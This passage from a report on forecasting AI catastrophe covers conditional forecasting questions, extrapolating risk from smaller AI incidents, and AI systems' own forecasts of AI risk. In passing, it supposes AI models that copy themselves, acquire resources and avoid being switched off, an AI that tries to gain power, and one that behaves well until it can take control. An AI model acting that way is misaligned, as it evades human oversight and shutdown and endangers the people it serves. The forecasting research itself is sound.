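### Early indicators and smaller incidents

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that should change people's long-run forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would shift their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

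The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is high only if the answer would matter and could plausibly go either way. Karger's interview includes a question that fails this test. The sceptics in the 22-person project gave a 1% chance that, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, they would have to lower it only to about 0.09% to be consistent, so they didn't expect to learn much from the answer.

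On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative new question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It provided 6.3% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Other useful questions were about smaller harms. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Another was whether developers would have to disable an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it tried to gain power.

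These results come from only eight people and measure how much they expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. In the 22-person project, the two sides started about 25 percentage points apart, and Karger says they expected even the best question resolving by 2030 to narrow that gap by only about one point.

Forecasts of smaller AI incidents can be checked because people would survive to record the outcomes. A benchmark could ask how many AI incidents each year will cause at least $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion in damage, and score the answers with a proper scoring rule. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing events that are likely enough to happen and serious enough to matter. In their example, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be alarming but is extremely unlikely, while deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would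 be weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from small incidents requires a long extrapolation. Suppose researchers have recorded 100 independent AI incidents that each killed at least ten people, and the probability of an incident reaching a given death toll seems to fall by 29% each time that toll doubles. About one such incident in 10,000 would then kill at least a billion people. But with only 100 incidents, the rate of decline is uncertain enough that the estimate ranges from about one in 1,600 to one in 63,000.

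Even that range assumes that small and large incidents have the same causes. If the greatest danger is an AI system that behaves well until it can take control, a low number of small incidents would be weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Many minor accidents could also lead companies and governments to improve their safeguards, making a catastrophe less likely.

### AI forecasts of AI risk

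AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and anyone can ask one for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have checked any published set of such forecasts. The obvious check is to compare them with human estimates, but the models' training data probably included those estimates, so agreement would be only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

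Researchers have also measured errors in opposite directions. AI models overestimated the probability of rare disasters in simulated cities, which suggests that their estimates of catastrophe could be too high. But they also underestimate growth, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have predicted slower AI progress than occurred, which suggests that their estimates could be too low.

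A useful forecast of AI risk would also have to include how the risk would change if, for example, governments slowed development. Alexander says the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year ago and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI systems have improved since then but are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now studying such questions by changing one thing in a saved FreeCiv game and replaying it to see how the outcomes differ.
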